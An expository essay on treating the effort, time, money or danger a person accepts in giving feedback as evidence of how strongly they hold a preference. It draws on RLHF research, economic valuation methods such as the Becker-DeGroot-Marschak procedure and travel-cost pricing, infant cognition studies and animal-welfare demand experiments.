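# Using the cost a person pays to give feedback as evidence of how much they care

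## What feedback says about direction and strength

People often correct robots, chatbots and other automated systems by pushing a robot arm aside, rewriting a sentence, pressing a thumbs-down button or switching the machine off. Engineers use this feedback to work out what people want and improve the system. Each correction shows which of two outcomes a person prefers. It also takes time or effort, if only a second of attention, and the amount it takes may be evidence of how much the person cares. Economists have similarly long measured what a thing is worth to people by what they will give up for it.

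Suppose a household robot is carrying a wet mop across a carpet. Ada, sitting beside its path, taps its arm, and the robot goes around. The next day the robot makes the same mistake while Ben is at the far end of the room. Ben gets up, walks over and pushes the arm hard. Both people have made a correction, meaning feedback that changes what a system did or is doing, and both corrections point in the same direction, toward keeping the wet mop off the carpet. Most observers would probably say that Ben minds a damp carpet more than Ada does, because they would infer how much he cares from the effort he made.

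### Direction and strength

The direction of a preference is which of two outcomes a person prefers. Its strength is how much better the preferred outcome is for that person, measured against something else they value. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. The choices show the direction of each preference but not which preference is stronger. The paper defines strength as a difference in utility, where the utility u(x) is a number for how good outcome x is to a person. The strength of a preference for x over y is therefore u(x) − u(y).

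Utility has no natural unit. Doubling all of a person's utilities, or adding ten to each, changes none of their choices, so a strength of 3 means nothing by itself. Strength has to be measured against a second good, such as time. If Ben would give up ten minutes of his evening to keep the carpet dry and two minutes to have the cushions straight, then the first preference, measured in minutes, is five times as strong as the second.

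Strength matters most when outcomes are uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a system that must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky action that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe is worth 0, the good result is worth 100, and the risky action succeeds 95% of the time, so its average value is 95. A person who values the mediocre result at 60 should want the system to take the risk, while a person who values it at 98 should not. Both people rank the three outcomes in the same order, so their rankings alone are not enough for the system to choose the right action for each of them.

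### Ordinal and cardinal data

Ordinal data give only the order of options, while cardinal data also give the size of the gaps between them. In a race, the finishing order is ordinal and the finishing times are cardinal.

Some labels record which answer a person prefers and roughly how strongly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) deals with training data in which people mark one answer as "negligibly better", "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better" than another. These grades put strengths in order, which a simple choice does not, but nobody knows how many slight improvements add up to one significant one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, find the same problem in rating scales, since a score of five out of five is not meaningfully five times as good as a score of one. Developers have sometimes discarded the grades before training. According to the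 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the AI company Anthropic collected early preference data on an eight-point scale and then reduced each answer to a binary signal.

### Learning a reward function from choices

A reward function is a formula that scores outcomes and is meant to represent what a person wants. Writing one is hard for most tasks, though easy for a thermostat, which can earn one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and zero otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where no one knows how to define success in terms of a robot's sensor readings. A robot with a crude formula may score well and still leave the table in a state its owner dislikes.

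They solved this by learning the reward function from pairwise choices. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each lasting one to two seconds, and said which they preferred. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. One program fitted a reward function that made the recorded choices likely, while another trained the robot or game player to score highly on that function. A comparison took three to five seconds on average, and the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Developers of language models adopted the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but had people compare two answers to a prompt instead of two clips.

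The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, then

P(person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The further A's score is above B's, the more likely the person is to pick A. With equal scores, the person picks A half the time. A lead of one point raises this to about 73 percent, and a lead of three points to about 95 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these percentages, because they depend only on the gap.

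The gaps between these scores make them look cardinal, but the gaps come from how often people choose one option over the other, and an easy choice can be trivial. Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of answers. In the first, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer contains accurate health information and the other contains dangerous advice. Almost everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same importance. Real datasets also tend to contain only one comparison per pair, so there is no frequency to measure, and the size of the gap depends on how the reward model generalises from other comparisons.

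### When every win counts once

Whitfill and Slocum use an example with three prompts and two language models to show what can go wrong. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, while Model B writes in a slightly better style on the other two.

| Prompt | Better model | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A, which avoids a critical error | 100 |
| Second prompt | B, on style | 0.2 |
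| Third prompt | B, on style | 0.2 |

A method that counts each comparison as a single win puts B ahead by two to one, even though A leads by 100 to 0.4 when the values are added up. At these rates, B would need more than 500 stylistic wins to make up for the one medical error.

The values are illustrative, but training does force trade-offs of this kind. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model directly on pairwise choices. The overall error fell, but it ended higher than it started on 27 percent of the examples. The model got worse on some prompts in exchange for getting better on others, and the data held no information about which losses people would mind. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred model. The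 difficulty grows when the choices come from many people. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes how a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's choices represents a "mythical user", whose utility may poorly reflect the average utility of real users.

### What it costs to give feedback

One remedy is to ask people how strong their preferences are, but this takes extra work, and people may judge the strength poorly. Another is to look at what they have already done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that people constantly give away information about what they want. A neat row of shoes by the door is evidence that someone put effort into arranging them. A person who switches a robot off in a panic shows that whatever it was about to do had a very low reward.

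Jeon and colleagues treat each such act as a choice from a set of options, which may include doing nothing. However, their general formula scores an option only by the robot behaviour it leads to, so it leaves out Ben's walk across the room. Many methods likewise use only the direction of a correction. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) train on corrections as pairwise preferences for the corrected behaviour over the original. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) also builds preferences from when the person steps in, but these too are pairwise comparisons.

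A feedback cost is the effort, time, money or risk that a person accepts in order to give feedback. It takes several forms:

- Physical effort, as in pushing a robot arm. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), guiding a robot by hand scored 31.7 for physical demand, against 3.8 for answering questions about preferences.
- Time, from the few seconds of a comparison to the half hour someone may spend rewriting a report.
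- Attention. The person has to notice the error, work out what is wrong and often find words for it.
- Money, for instance when a customer pays for another attempt at an image.
- Social cost, such as the awkwardness of overruling a machine that a colleague has just praised.
- Danger, as when someone reaches into the path of a moving machine.

The RLHF textbook puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000. The developer pays that sum, so it is evidence of how much the developer wants the data, not of how much the annotators care which answer is better.

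Feedback ranges from clicking a thumbs icon, which takes almost no effort, to intervening, which means taking control from a system or stopping it while it acts. In between, comparisons and ratings require the person to read or watch first, and a written comment also has to be composed. To make an edit, the person has to produce the better version themselves. With a robot, a person can push the arm or demonstrate the whole task. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the option of moving objects in the scene instead of the robot.

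The same form of feedback can vary in cost. Pressing an off switch within reach takes one movement of a finger, but pressing the same switch on the far side of a running machine may be much harder. The choice of form can also be informative because, as Jeon and colleagues point out, a person who turned the robot off also decided against correcting it or speaking to it.

### Costs people choose and costs interfaces impose

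A contractor who compares clips for a living spends four seconds on each pair because the job requires it, whether or not the difference between the clips matters, so the time spent is no evidence of how strong a preference is. It may not even be evidence that the contractor has one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on a finding from survey research that people who must answer a question often give an answer without holding any opinion, known as a non-attitude. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They accept that many comparisons, especially between clearly better and worse answers, do record real preferences. But people without an opinion did the same task as everyone else, so completing the task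 doesn't show that someone had a preference.

Unrequested feedback is different because the person could have given none. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) call it proactive, and they call feedback that answers a request reactive. They suggest reading an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a sign of a very positive or very negative reaction, taking into account how often the user clicks either one.

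Users rarely click feedback buttons, but rarity alone does not make a click a sign of strong feeling. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), software developers rated about 0.6 percent of their turns with a coding assistant. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 clicks on "dislike" in a sample of 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant, along with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. Repeating a request may bring a usable answer, while a click does almost nothing for the user's task. A user who asks three times and never clicks may therefore be far more annoyed than one who does. Hong and colleagues also regard the click as an immediate reaction made without deliberation, which makes it hard to treat as an effort the user weighed and chose to make.

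In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw on organisational psychology to explain why people withhold feedback: they give detailed feedback only when they expect its benefits to outweigh its cognitive, temporal and social costs. (A threshold model expresses this assumption as a formula.) In their experiment, twenty people worked on tasks with ChatGPT and with a redesigned version that made feedback easier to express. They gave more frequent and better feedback in the redesigned version. It seems unlikely that they cared more about the outcome there, so the difference probably came from the interface. In practice, most feedback costs are therefore partly imposed and partly chosen: the designer sets the minimum, and the user decides whether to give feedback at all and whether to do more than the minimum.

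### What Ada and Ben spent

Ben chose how much effort to make, which counts in favour of the observers who thought he cared more. But Ada never had the chance to make as much effort, because she was sitting next to the robot and a tap was enough. She might have crossed two rooms to save the carpet if she had needed to. Ben may have pushed hard because he is strong, or because he believes that the robot ignores a light touch. Each of these is a confound, meaning anything other than strength of preference that changes how much effort a person puts into giving feedback.

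Kaufmann and colleagues face the same difficulty with the time people take to choose between two options. Faster answers often go with stronger preferences, but some people are quicker than others and some questions are harder to read, so the relation is most dependable within one person and one kind of task. For a push, an edit or a walk across the room, we also need to know when the effort reflects the strength of the person's preference and when it reflects something else.

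## How a paid cost becomes an estimate of strength

Ben's walk across the room is evidence of how much he cares only if we assume something about how he decided to walk. The simplest assumption is that he weighed the trouble of walking against what he expected to get from it.

Let D be the gain, which here is the strength of Ben's preference for a dry carpet. Let c be the cost of the walk and the push, and let p be the chance, as Ben sees it, that the push will work. Under the threshold model, he acts if

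p × D > c

Dividing both sides by p gives D > c/p. If the correction takes Ben two minutes and he thinks it has an even chance of working, then a dry carpet must be worth more than four minutes to him. Four minutes is only a lower bound, because Ben would have made the same walk if a dry carpet had been worth a whole afternoon to him.

Ada's one-second tap, at the same even chance, gives a lower bound of only two seconds. She may still care more than Ben does, because the strength of her preference could be far above that bound.

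The value of p is how much Ben thinks his push raises the chance that the robot turns aside. If he thinks that chance is 30 percent without the push and 90 percent with it, p is 0.6. D covers everything he expects the correction to change. If he believes the robot will learn from one push and spare the next ten carpets, his four minutes are a bound on all ten together, or 24 seconds each.

### What silence adds

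Suppose Cleo sits in Ben's chair on the third day, sees the robot heading for the carpet and stays where she is. If the walk would take her two minutes and she also thinks a push has an even chance of working, then a dry carpet is worth at most four minutes to her. Her inaction gives an upper bound of c/p, whereas Ben's action gave a lower bound.

The upper bound holds only if Cleo noticed the fault and could have done something about it. If she had her back to the robot, her silence is no evidence. If she thinks the robot ignores people, her silence is very weak evidence, because with p at 0.02 the bound rises from four minutes to 100 minutes.

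In US health insurance, patients who stay silent are clearly not indifferent. Insurers often require a doctor to get approval before a treatment, and patients can appeal a refusal. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of refusals by private insurers in the Medicare programme, but 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Newer figures for the same kind of insurer, in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, show that appeals are still rare and 67 percent succeed.

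The nearly nine in ten patients who did not appeal probably did not all have little use for the treatment. Some may not have known that they could appeal, and others may have been too ill to do the paperwork. Some probably underrated their chances. A patient who expects a 10 percent chance of success will appeal only if the treatment is worth ten times the trouble, while one who expects 80 percent needs it to be worth only 1.25 times the trouble. The patients who appealed may have had the strongest cases, so the rest might have won less often. But the bound depends on what patients believe about their chances, and an observer who uses the true success rate will underestimate how much those who did not appeal cared.

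### Allowing for error

The threshold model is too exact, because people misjudge costs, act on impulse and let things go that they would have liked to fix. A noisy version adds a random error to the person's judgement. With p set to 1 for simplicity,

P(act) = Φ(D − c)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. D and c are measured in units of the typical error. If Ben's judgements are typically off by five minutes, then D = 3 means a gain worth 15 minutes. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) uses a formula of this kind to model when a person takes control of a robot.

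Now suppose an observer knows that someone's preference is either strong (D = 3) or weak (D = 1) and considers the two equally likely. At a cost of 2, a person with a strong preference acts 84 percent of the time and a person with a weak one 16 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who acted has a strong preference is 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.16), or 0.84. The same calculation at other costs gives:

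| Cost | Strong: acts | Weak: acts | All who act | Chance of "strong" after acting | Chance of "strong" after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 84% | 92% | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.1% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.46 |

When feedback is free, nearly everyone gives it, so receiving it barely moves the observer's estimate from 0.50. At a cost of 4, a single correction almost proves a strong preference, but only 8 percent of people make one. The others' silence provides almost no evidence, because most people with strong preferences are silent too.

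An observer who always guesses the likelier strength is right 84 percent of the time at a cost of 2 (the middle row), but only 58 percent of the time at a cost of 0 or 4. The most useful cost is halfway between the two strengths, so it depends on which strengths the observer wants to tell apart. For example, a cost that distinguishes mild annoyance from indifference will not distinguish annoyance from fury.

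The 0.99 in the bottom row also depends on everyone following the formula. Suppose that 5 percent of people act for an unrelated reason, such as pressing a button by accident, and that everyone else follows the formula. The chance of "strong" after acting then falls from 0.99 to 0.80 at a cost of 4, but only from 0.84 to 0.81 at a cost of 2. The drop is larger at a cost of 4 because real corrections are rarer, so accidental ones make up more of the total.

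Inattention makes silence weaker evidence. If people notice the fault only half the time, silence at a cost of 2 lowers the chance of "strong" to 0.39 instead of 0.16. A correction at that cost is as informative as before, since people can correct only the faults they notice.

### Trying again

Someone who spends a minute on each of ten attempts makes ten separate decisions, and in each one the minutes already spent are gone whatever they do next. Each attempt implies that, at that moment, p × D was greater than the cost of one more minute. The ten attempts together don't show that success was worth at least ten minutes to that person.

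Persistence is informative when the person's hope falls. Suppose Ben tries to redirect the robot by voice, at a cost of one minute per attempt. He thinks there is an even chance that it can hear him at all and that, if it can, each attempt will work half the time. His first attempt therefore has a one in four chance. Every failure makes it more likely that the robot is deaf to him, and Bayes' rule gives the chances for the later attempts:

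| Attempt | Chance of success, as Ben sees it | Minutes spent, including this one | A dry carpet must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 2 | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 3 | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 1 in 18 | 4 | 18 minutes |

Ben has spent three minutes by the end of his third attempt, but making that attempt with only a one in ten chance of success implies that the gain is worth more than 10 minutes to him. If he then gives up, the observer can also infer that it is worth at most 18 minutes.

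Further attempts do not raise the lower bound on how much Ben cares if he stays equally hopeful that the next one will work. Suppose he knows the robot can hear him and that each attempt has a one in four chance of success, however many have failed. If the carpet is worth five minutes to him, another one-minute attempt is always worthwhile, since a quarter of five is 1.25. After an unlucky run he may have spent ten minutes or more on something worth five, and an observer who added up the minutes would overestimate how much he cared by a factor of two or more.

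Users can also become more hopeful after a failed attempt. Someone who works out why a chatbot misunderstood a request may expect a reworded version to do better, and would then need a weaker preference to try again than to try the first time. Repeating the same words after a failure is probably better evidence of a strong preference, though some users do this because they know that the system's answers vary.

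In the noisy model, repeating a correction adds evidence that the person cares strongly, even when p stays the same. A second correction at a cost of 2 raises the chance of "strong" from 0.84 to 0.97, provided that the errors behind the two corrections are independent. They often won't be, since a person who overrates a problem once is likely to overrate it again a minute later. Tiredness also complicates the calculation, because it makes each attempt cost more than the last.

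### Infants make the same inference

People begin to infer value from effort before they can talk. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 infants cartoons of a round character who could approach either of two others. In the first experiment, a barrier fell into the character's path. The character jumped a low barrier but turned back from a medium one when approaching one target, and jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one when approaching the other.

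These events set a lower and an upper limit on each value, as Ben's attempts and his giving up did. The first target is worth more than a low jump and less than a medium one, and the second is worth more than a medium jump and less than a high one. The refusals count as evidence because the character looked up at each barrier before backing away and had cleared the medium barrier for the other target.

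The infants then saw the character between the two targets with nothing in the way. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. These infants looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when the character chose the target it had made less effort to reach, and 21.8 seconds when it chose the other. Two further experiments found the same pattern using ramps of different steepness (30.9 seconds against 27.1) and gaps of different width (23.1 against 17.5) instead of barriers, so the infants were not simply responding to height or distance. The character had approached both targets equally often and with the same cheerful noise, so its effort was the only clue to which one it preferred.

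Liu and colleagues explain the results with the formula U = R − C, where the utility of an action is the reward of the goal minus the cost of reaching it. This is the threshold model with success guaranteed. The observer assumes that others act according to this formula and infers their rewards from their actions. Simpler models that tracked only costs or only rewards could not account for all the findings. The infants' looking times indicate that they expected the character to prefer one target, but not whether they had a sense of how strong that preference was.

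*Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) later extended the inference to danger by varying the depth of a trench instead of its width. Every jump was physically identical and succeeded, so only the possible fall differed. Thirty-two 13-month-olds looked longer when the character chose the target for which it had risked the smaller fall (24.6 seconds against 21.5). The 10-month-olds showed no reliable difference (19.5 against 19.2), but a direct comparison of the two ages on this task was also inconclusive, so it is uncertain when the ability appears.

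Liu and colleagues consider two ways to put danger into the formula, either subtracting a fixed penalty for a dangerous action or multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability. The threshold model can use the second method. If reaching past a moving robot arm carries a one in 1,000 chance of an injury that Ben would give up 3,000 minutes to avoid, the danger adds three minutes to c. Again, the person's belief is what matters. Liu and colleagues describe a parent chasing a child running along a cliff. The parent knowingly accepts a danger to save the child, which is evidence of how much the child matters to the parent. The child doesn't know about the danger, so the running is no evidence that the child values the game above safety.

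### When the act is its own reward

The inference also fails if people like doing the costly thing. Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together*, showed 14-month-olds two characters who had to push blocks aside to reach their apples. When each character had its own block to push, the infants looked longer at the harder route, which suggests that they expected the easier one. When the harder route had a single large block that the characters could push together, the infants looked longer at the easier route, even though working together took three pushes each instead of one. The infants may have assumed that cooperating is valuable in itself. They may also have ignored effort when the characters cooperated, since they showed no clear expectation when both routes required teamwork.

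If giving feedback is worth v to a person in itself, they give it when p × D + v > c, so the lower bound on D falls to (c − v)/p. For a user who enjoys telling off a chatbot, v may be as large as c, in which case even a long, furious complaint doesn't show that the error mattered to them.

Political scientists met this problem when they applied the threshold model to voting. If voting takes half an hour and the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in ten million, the model implies that a voter would give up about 570 years to see their preferred party win. In 1968, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook addressed this by adding a term for the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen. *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), a look back at their article of the same name, describes the later worry that they might have made voting rational only by "rendering the concept of rationality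 a tautology". The model can fit any behavior if v can take any value.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Different combinations of the other terms can also produce the same behavior. With p restored, the noisy model depends on p × D − c, so a person who acts 84 percent of the time has p × D − c = 1. That person might have a gain of 3, a cost of 2 and certainty of success. They might also have a gain of 20, a cost of 1 and a one in ten chance of success, or a gain of 1, no cost and certainty of success. The first two gains differ by a factor of almost seven, and observing the person more times in the same situation won't show which is right.

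Many combinations of preferences and beliefs can produce exactly the same choices. Economists call this the identification problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes it in two fields that infer what people want from what they do. These are a branch of economics and inverse reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that works out a reward function from behaviour.

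Researchers deal with this by making assumptions. They often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which would fix p, though the insurance appeals give some reason to doubt this assumption. They may also assume a value for one option, typically by setting the value of doing nothing to zero. That is reasonable for Cleo in her chair, but an employee whose job is to supervise the robot may get into trouble for staying silent. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, a model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

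A better remedy, where it is possible, is to vary the cost. Suppose an experimenter moves Ben's chair further and further from the carpet and finds the distance at which he gets up half the time. At that point p × D equals c. When Ben knows that the robot always obeys a push, he tolerates eight extra minutes of walking. When he knows that it obeys half the time, he tolerates three. If k stands for everything else the correction costs him, then

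D − k = 8

0.5 × D − k = 3

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.5 × D = 5, so a dry carpet is worth ten minutes to Ben, and k is two minutes. If he enjoys pushing robots, that lowers k and leaves D unchanged. For the method to work, the costs must be in known units and Ben's feelings about carpets must stay the same throughout, though they may change after twenty damp carpets. Changes that designers make for other reasons can provide similar evidence. If moving a button adds two seconds to each correction, the corrections that disappear are probably those that users barely thought worth making.

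### The assumption that remains

Even this experiment depends on the assumption that Ben weighs costs against gains. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

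Varying the cost does not help determine what Ben wants, because three different accounts predict the same walk at every distance and with every robot. Ben may want a dry carpet and be good at getting what he wants. He may want a damp carpet but always do the opposite of what would serve him. Or he may want nothing and get up out of habit. The ambiguity remains even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann suppose.

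They show that a preference for simple explanations, which solves similar problems of inference elsewhere, does not pick out the right account of Ben. The perverse account is only slightly more complex than the sensible one, if complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the theory. Turning the sensible account into the perverse one takes only two minus signs, one on the wants and one on the planner. The account in which Ben wants nothing may even be simpler than the sensible one, because it does not have to describe his real biases.

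Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people can reasonably want or how they can reasonably pursue it. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being foolish. The infants' expectations may be an early example, although Liu and colleagues leave open whether babies learn them or start out with them. The threshold model is also a normative assumption. It is a mild one for a person crossing a room to save a carpet, but much stronger for somebody clicking through a hundred answers late at night.

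Researchers can test the assumption where they already know what people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers observed people doing tasks with known rewards, estimated how reliably people pursued those rewards, and used the estimates to model their behaviour. In one such study, researchers estimated drivers' skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle.

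Medical billing offers the same opportunity outside the laboratory. When an insurer refuses to pay a claim, the doctor can correct and resubmit it or give up the money. *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away* follows these exchanges between American doctors and many different insurers. Because the amount at stake is known, the point at which doctors give up is evidence of what haggling costs them. Between that cost and the money they never collect, doctors lose 18 percent of their revenue from Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and 2.4 percent from commercial insurers. This method uses a known gain to estimate an unknown cost, whereas inferring the strength of a preference requires a cost in known units, often most conveniently money.

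## Measuring strength by price

Shop prices are costs in known units. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers only through their purchases. If Ada buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, this shows that she prefers tea. If she is consistent, she will not switch to coffee next week if she can still afford tea. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which applies the idea to the choices of AI models, describes a revealed preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. By that definition, Ada's purchase shows which drink she prefers but not how strongly she prefers it.

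Ada's choices show how strong her preference is once money is among the options. Suppose she would pay $5, but not $7, for a repair that stops the robot from wetting her carpet. Each choice shows only which option she prefers, but together they place the repair's value to her between $5 and $7, and choices at prices in between would narrow the range. Her willingness to pay is the most she would give up to get the repair. It measures the strength of her preference in dollars as long as each dollar matters equally to her, which is a reasonable assumption for a $6 repair but doubtful for a $60,000 one. A dollar also matters more to some people than to others, so comparing people requires further assumptions.

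A single posted price gives only a bound, just as Ben's walk did. Asking Ada for the most she would pay is quicker, but she has reasons to misstate it. She will name a low figure if she expects the seller to charge whatever she says, and a high one if she expects never to pay and wants the seller to offer the repair.

### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a way around this in 1964. In its usual form it has four steps:

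1. Ada states the most she would pay.
2. A random draw sets the price, which her statement cannot affect.
3. If the price is no higher than her statement, she gets the repair and pays the drawn price.
4. If the price is higher, she pays nothing and gets nothing.

Suppose the repair is worth $6 to her and every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely. If she overstates and says $8, her exaggeration makes a difference only when the price falls between $6 and $8. In those cases she buys at a loss, which averages $1. If she says $4, her understatement makes a difference only when the price falls between $4 and $6, and she then misses a bargain worth $1 on average. Either range comes up a fifth of the time, so either misstatement costs her 20 cents on average. In general, if she states b, her expected gain in dollars is

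(6b − b²/2) / 10

This is largest at b = 6, where it is $1.80. Honesty is Ada's best choice even if she doesn't care about averages, because at every possible price, telling the truth leaves her at least as well off as any other statement would.

The procedure gives people little incentive to avoid small errors. Saying $5 instead of $6 costs Ada five cents on average, so she has little reason to think hard about the last dollar. People also misunderstand the rules, and *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites research on how the procedure fails with inexperienced participants. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) describes a problem that explaining the rules wouldn't fix. If people have to do some work to learn what a product is worth to them, the procedure gives them a reason to report what they believe but may not give them enough reason to find out.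 Even so, market researchers often use the procedure as a benchmark. *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2020) did so for a university sweatshirt, citing earlier work that found no significant difference between the procedure's results and those from real purchases.

### Distance and danger as prices

Many valuable things are free, so we can't observe how demand for them changes with price. In 1947 the economist Harold Hotelling suggested treating the cost of traveling to a free national park as its price. Suppose two towns of the same size lie near a park. A round trip costs $10 from the nearer town, whose residents make 3,000 visits a year, and $30 from the farther one, whose residents make 1,000. If residents of both towns have similar tastes, a $20 entrance fee would raise the cost from the nearer town to $30 and should cut its visits to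 1,000.

A curve through many such points shows how many visits people would make at each price. If the curve is a straight line in this example, no one visits once the price reaches $40. The 3,000 visits from the nearer town are then worth between $10 and $40 each, or $25 on average, and cost $10 each. Economists call the difference, an average of $15 per visit, the consumer surplus.

The method resembles moving Ben's chair away from the carpet, except that nobody assigned people to their towns, so keen walkers may have moved close to the park. Some visitors enjoy the drive, and others are also visiting relatives. The economist must also put a price on the hours spent travelling, usually based on wages.

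Wages can also put a price on danger. Suppose two building jobs are alike except that one pays $1,000 more a year and carries an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. If 10,000 workers take the dangerous job, on average one more of them will die each year, and together they will receive an extra $10 million. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. It scales up the payment for a small risk, and is not the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death. Workers who take the dangerous job need at most $1,000 to accept the risk, while those who refuse it would need more. Real jobs also differ in noise, dirt and workers' bargaining power, so economists have to separate the payment for danger from the effects of these other differences on wages.

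All of this assumes that workers know the danger. If builders don't know that the insulation contains asbestos, their ordinary wages are no evidence that they place a low value on their lungs. Like the child running along the cliff, they never chose to accept the danger.

### What animals will work for

Animals cannot name a price, so researchers who study animal welfare make something harder to reach and record how much effort an animal will make to get it.

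The best-known case concerns mink on fur farms. In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001), Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough gave each animal access to compartments that held such things as an extra nest, toys, a tunnel and a pool of water. Science News' *Consumer survey caged mink value water* reports that the study used eight males and eight females, each in its own warren. To enter a compartment, a mink had to push open a door. The researchers loaded the doors with weights from zero to 1.25 kilograms (an adult mink weighs roughly two kilograms) and kept each weight in place for seven days.

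The researchers compared the compartments on four measures. The first was the total work a mink did to visit each compartment, and the second was the heaviest door it would push, known as the reservation price. The other two come from the demand curve, which plots how often the animal visits against the price of a visit. The area under the curve gives a consumer surplus, as it did for the park, and the steepness gives the elasticity, which is how sharply visits fall as the price rises. The pool came first on all four measures. Shutting the mink out of the pool raised their levels of the stress hormone cortisol as much as withholding food did. These mink had grown up in farm conditions, and their line had been in captivity for seventy generations.

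*Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* (Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers distinguish necessities from luxuries by how much consumption falls when the price rises. Consumption of a necessity hardly falls, while consumption of a luxury falls a lot. In one experiment it describes, mice had to press a switch more and more times for each visit to a running wheel or one of two tunnel systems. Their visits to the tunnel systems became less frequent, but their visits to the wheel did not.

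A later mouse experiment shows that the two readings of a demand curve can conflict. Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, began with 12 female mice, which lived together and entered a test cage one at a time. In one corner, a mouse could drink for ten seconds after poking a sensor with its nose, and the required number of pokes rose by one each day. In the next corner, a different liquid always took one poke. A mouse's trial ended after two days in a row without making the required number of pokes. The table gives the highest number of pokes any mouse made for a drink and the approximate fall in drinking visits each time the required number doubled, calculated from the published slopes.

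| Liquid with a rising price | Liquid for one poke | Highest price paid (pokes) | Fall in visits when price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Bitter quinine | 64, when the trial ended | 15% |
| Water | Sour solution | 22 | 61% |
| Apple juice | Water | 22 | 65% |
| Almond milk | Water | 18 | 67% |
| Sweeter sugar water | Water | 13 | 59% |
| Water | Salty solution | 7 | 70% |
| Water | Water | 7 | 42% |

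Avoiding quinine mattered most on either measure. Ten of the 12 mice were still making 64 pokes for plain water when the researchers stopped. The bottom row is odd because some mice made seven pokes for water they could have had next door for one. Almond milk is well ahead of this water by highest price, but the water looks more like a necessity by steepness, probably because the mice drank a lot of almond milk when it took few pokes, so consumption had further to fall.

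The highest price also seems to be the safer measure for other reasons. *Is out of sight out of mind?* tested six mink with and without the sight and smell of the resource at the point of choice, and only the highest price, out of five measures, stayed the same in both conditions. *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals* warns that demand curves based on the time an animal spends with a resource may underestimate how much the animal uses it when access is costly.

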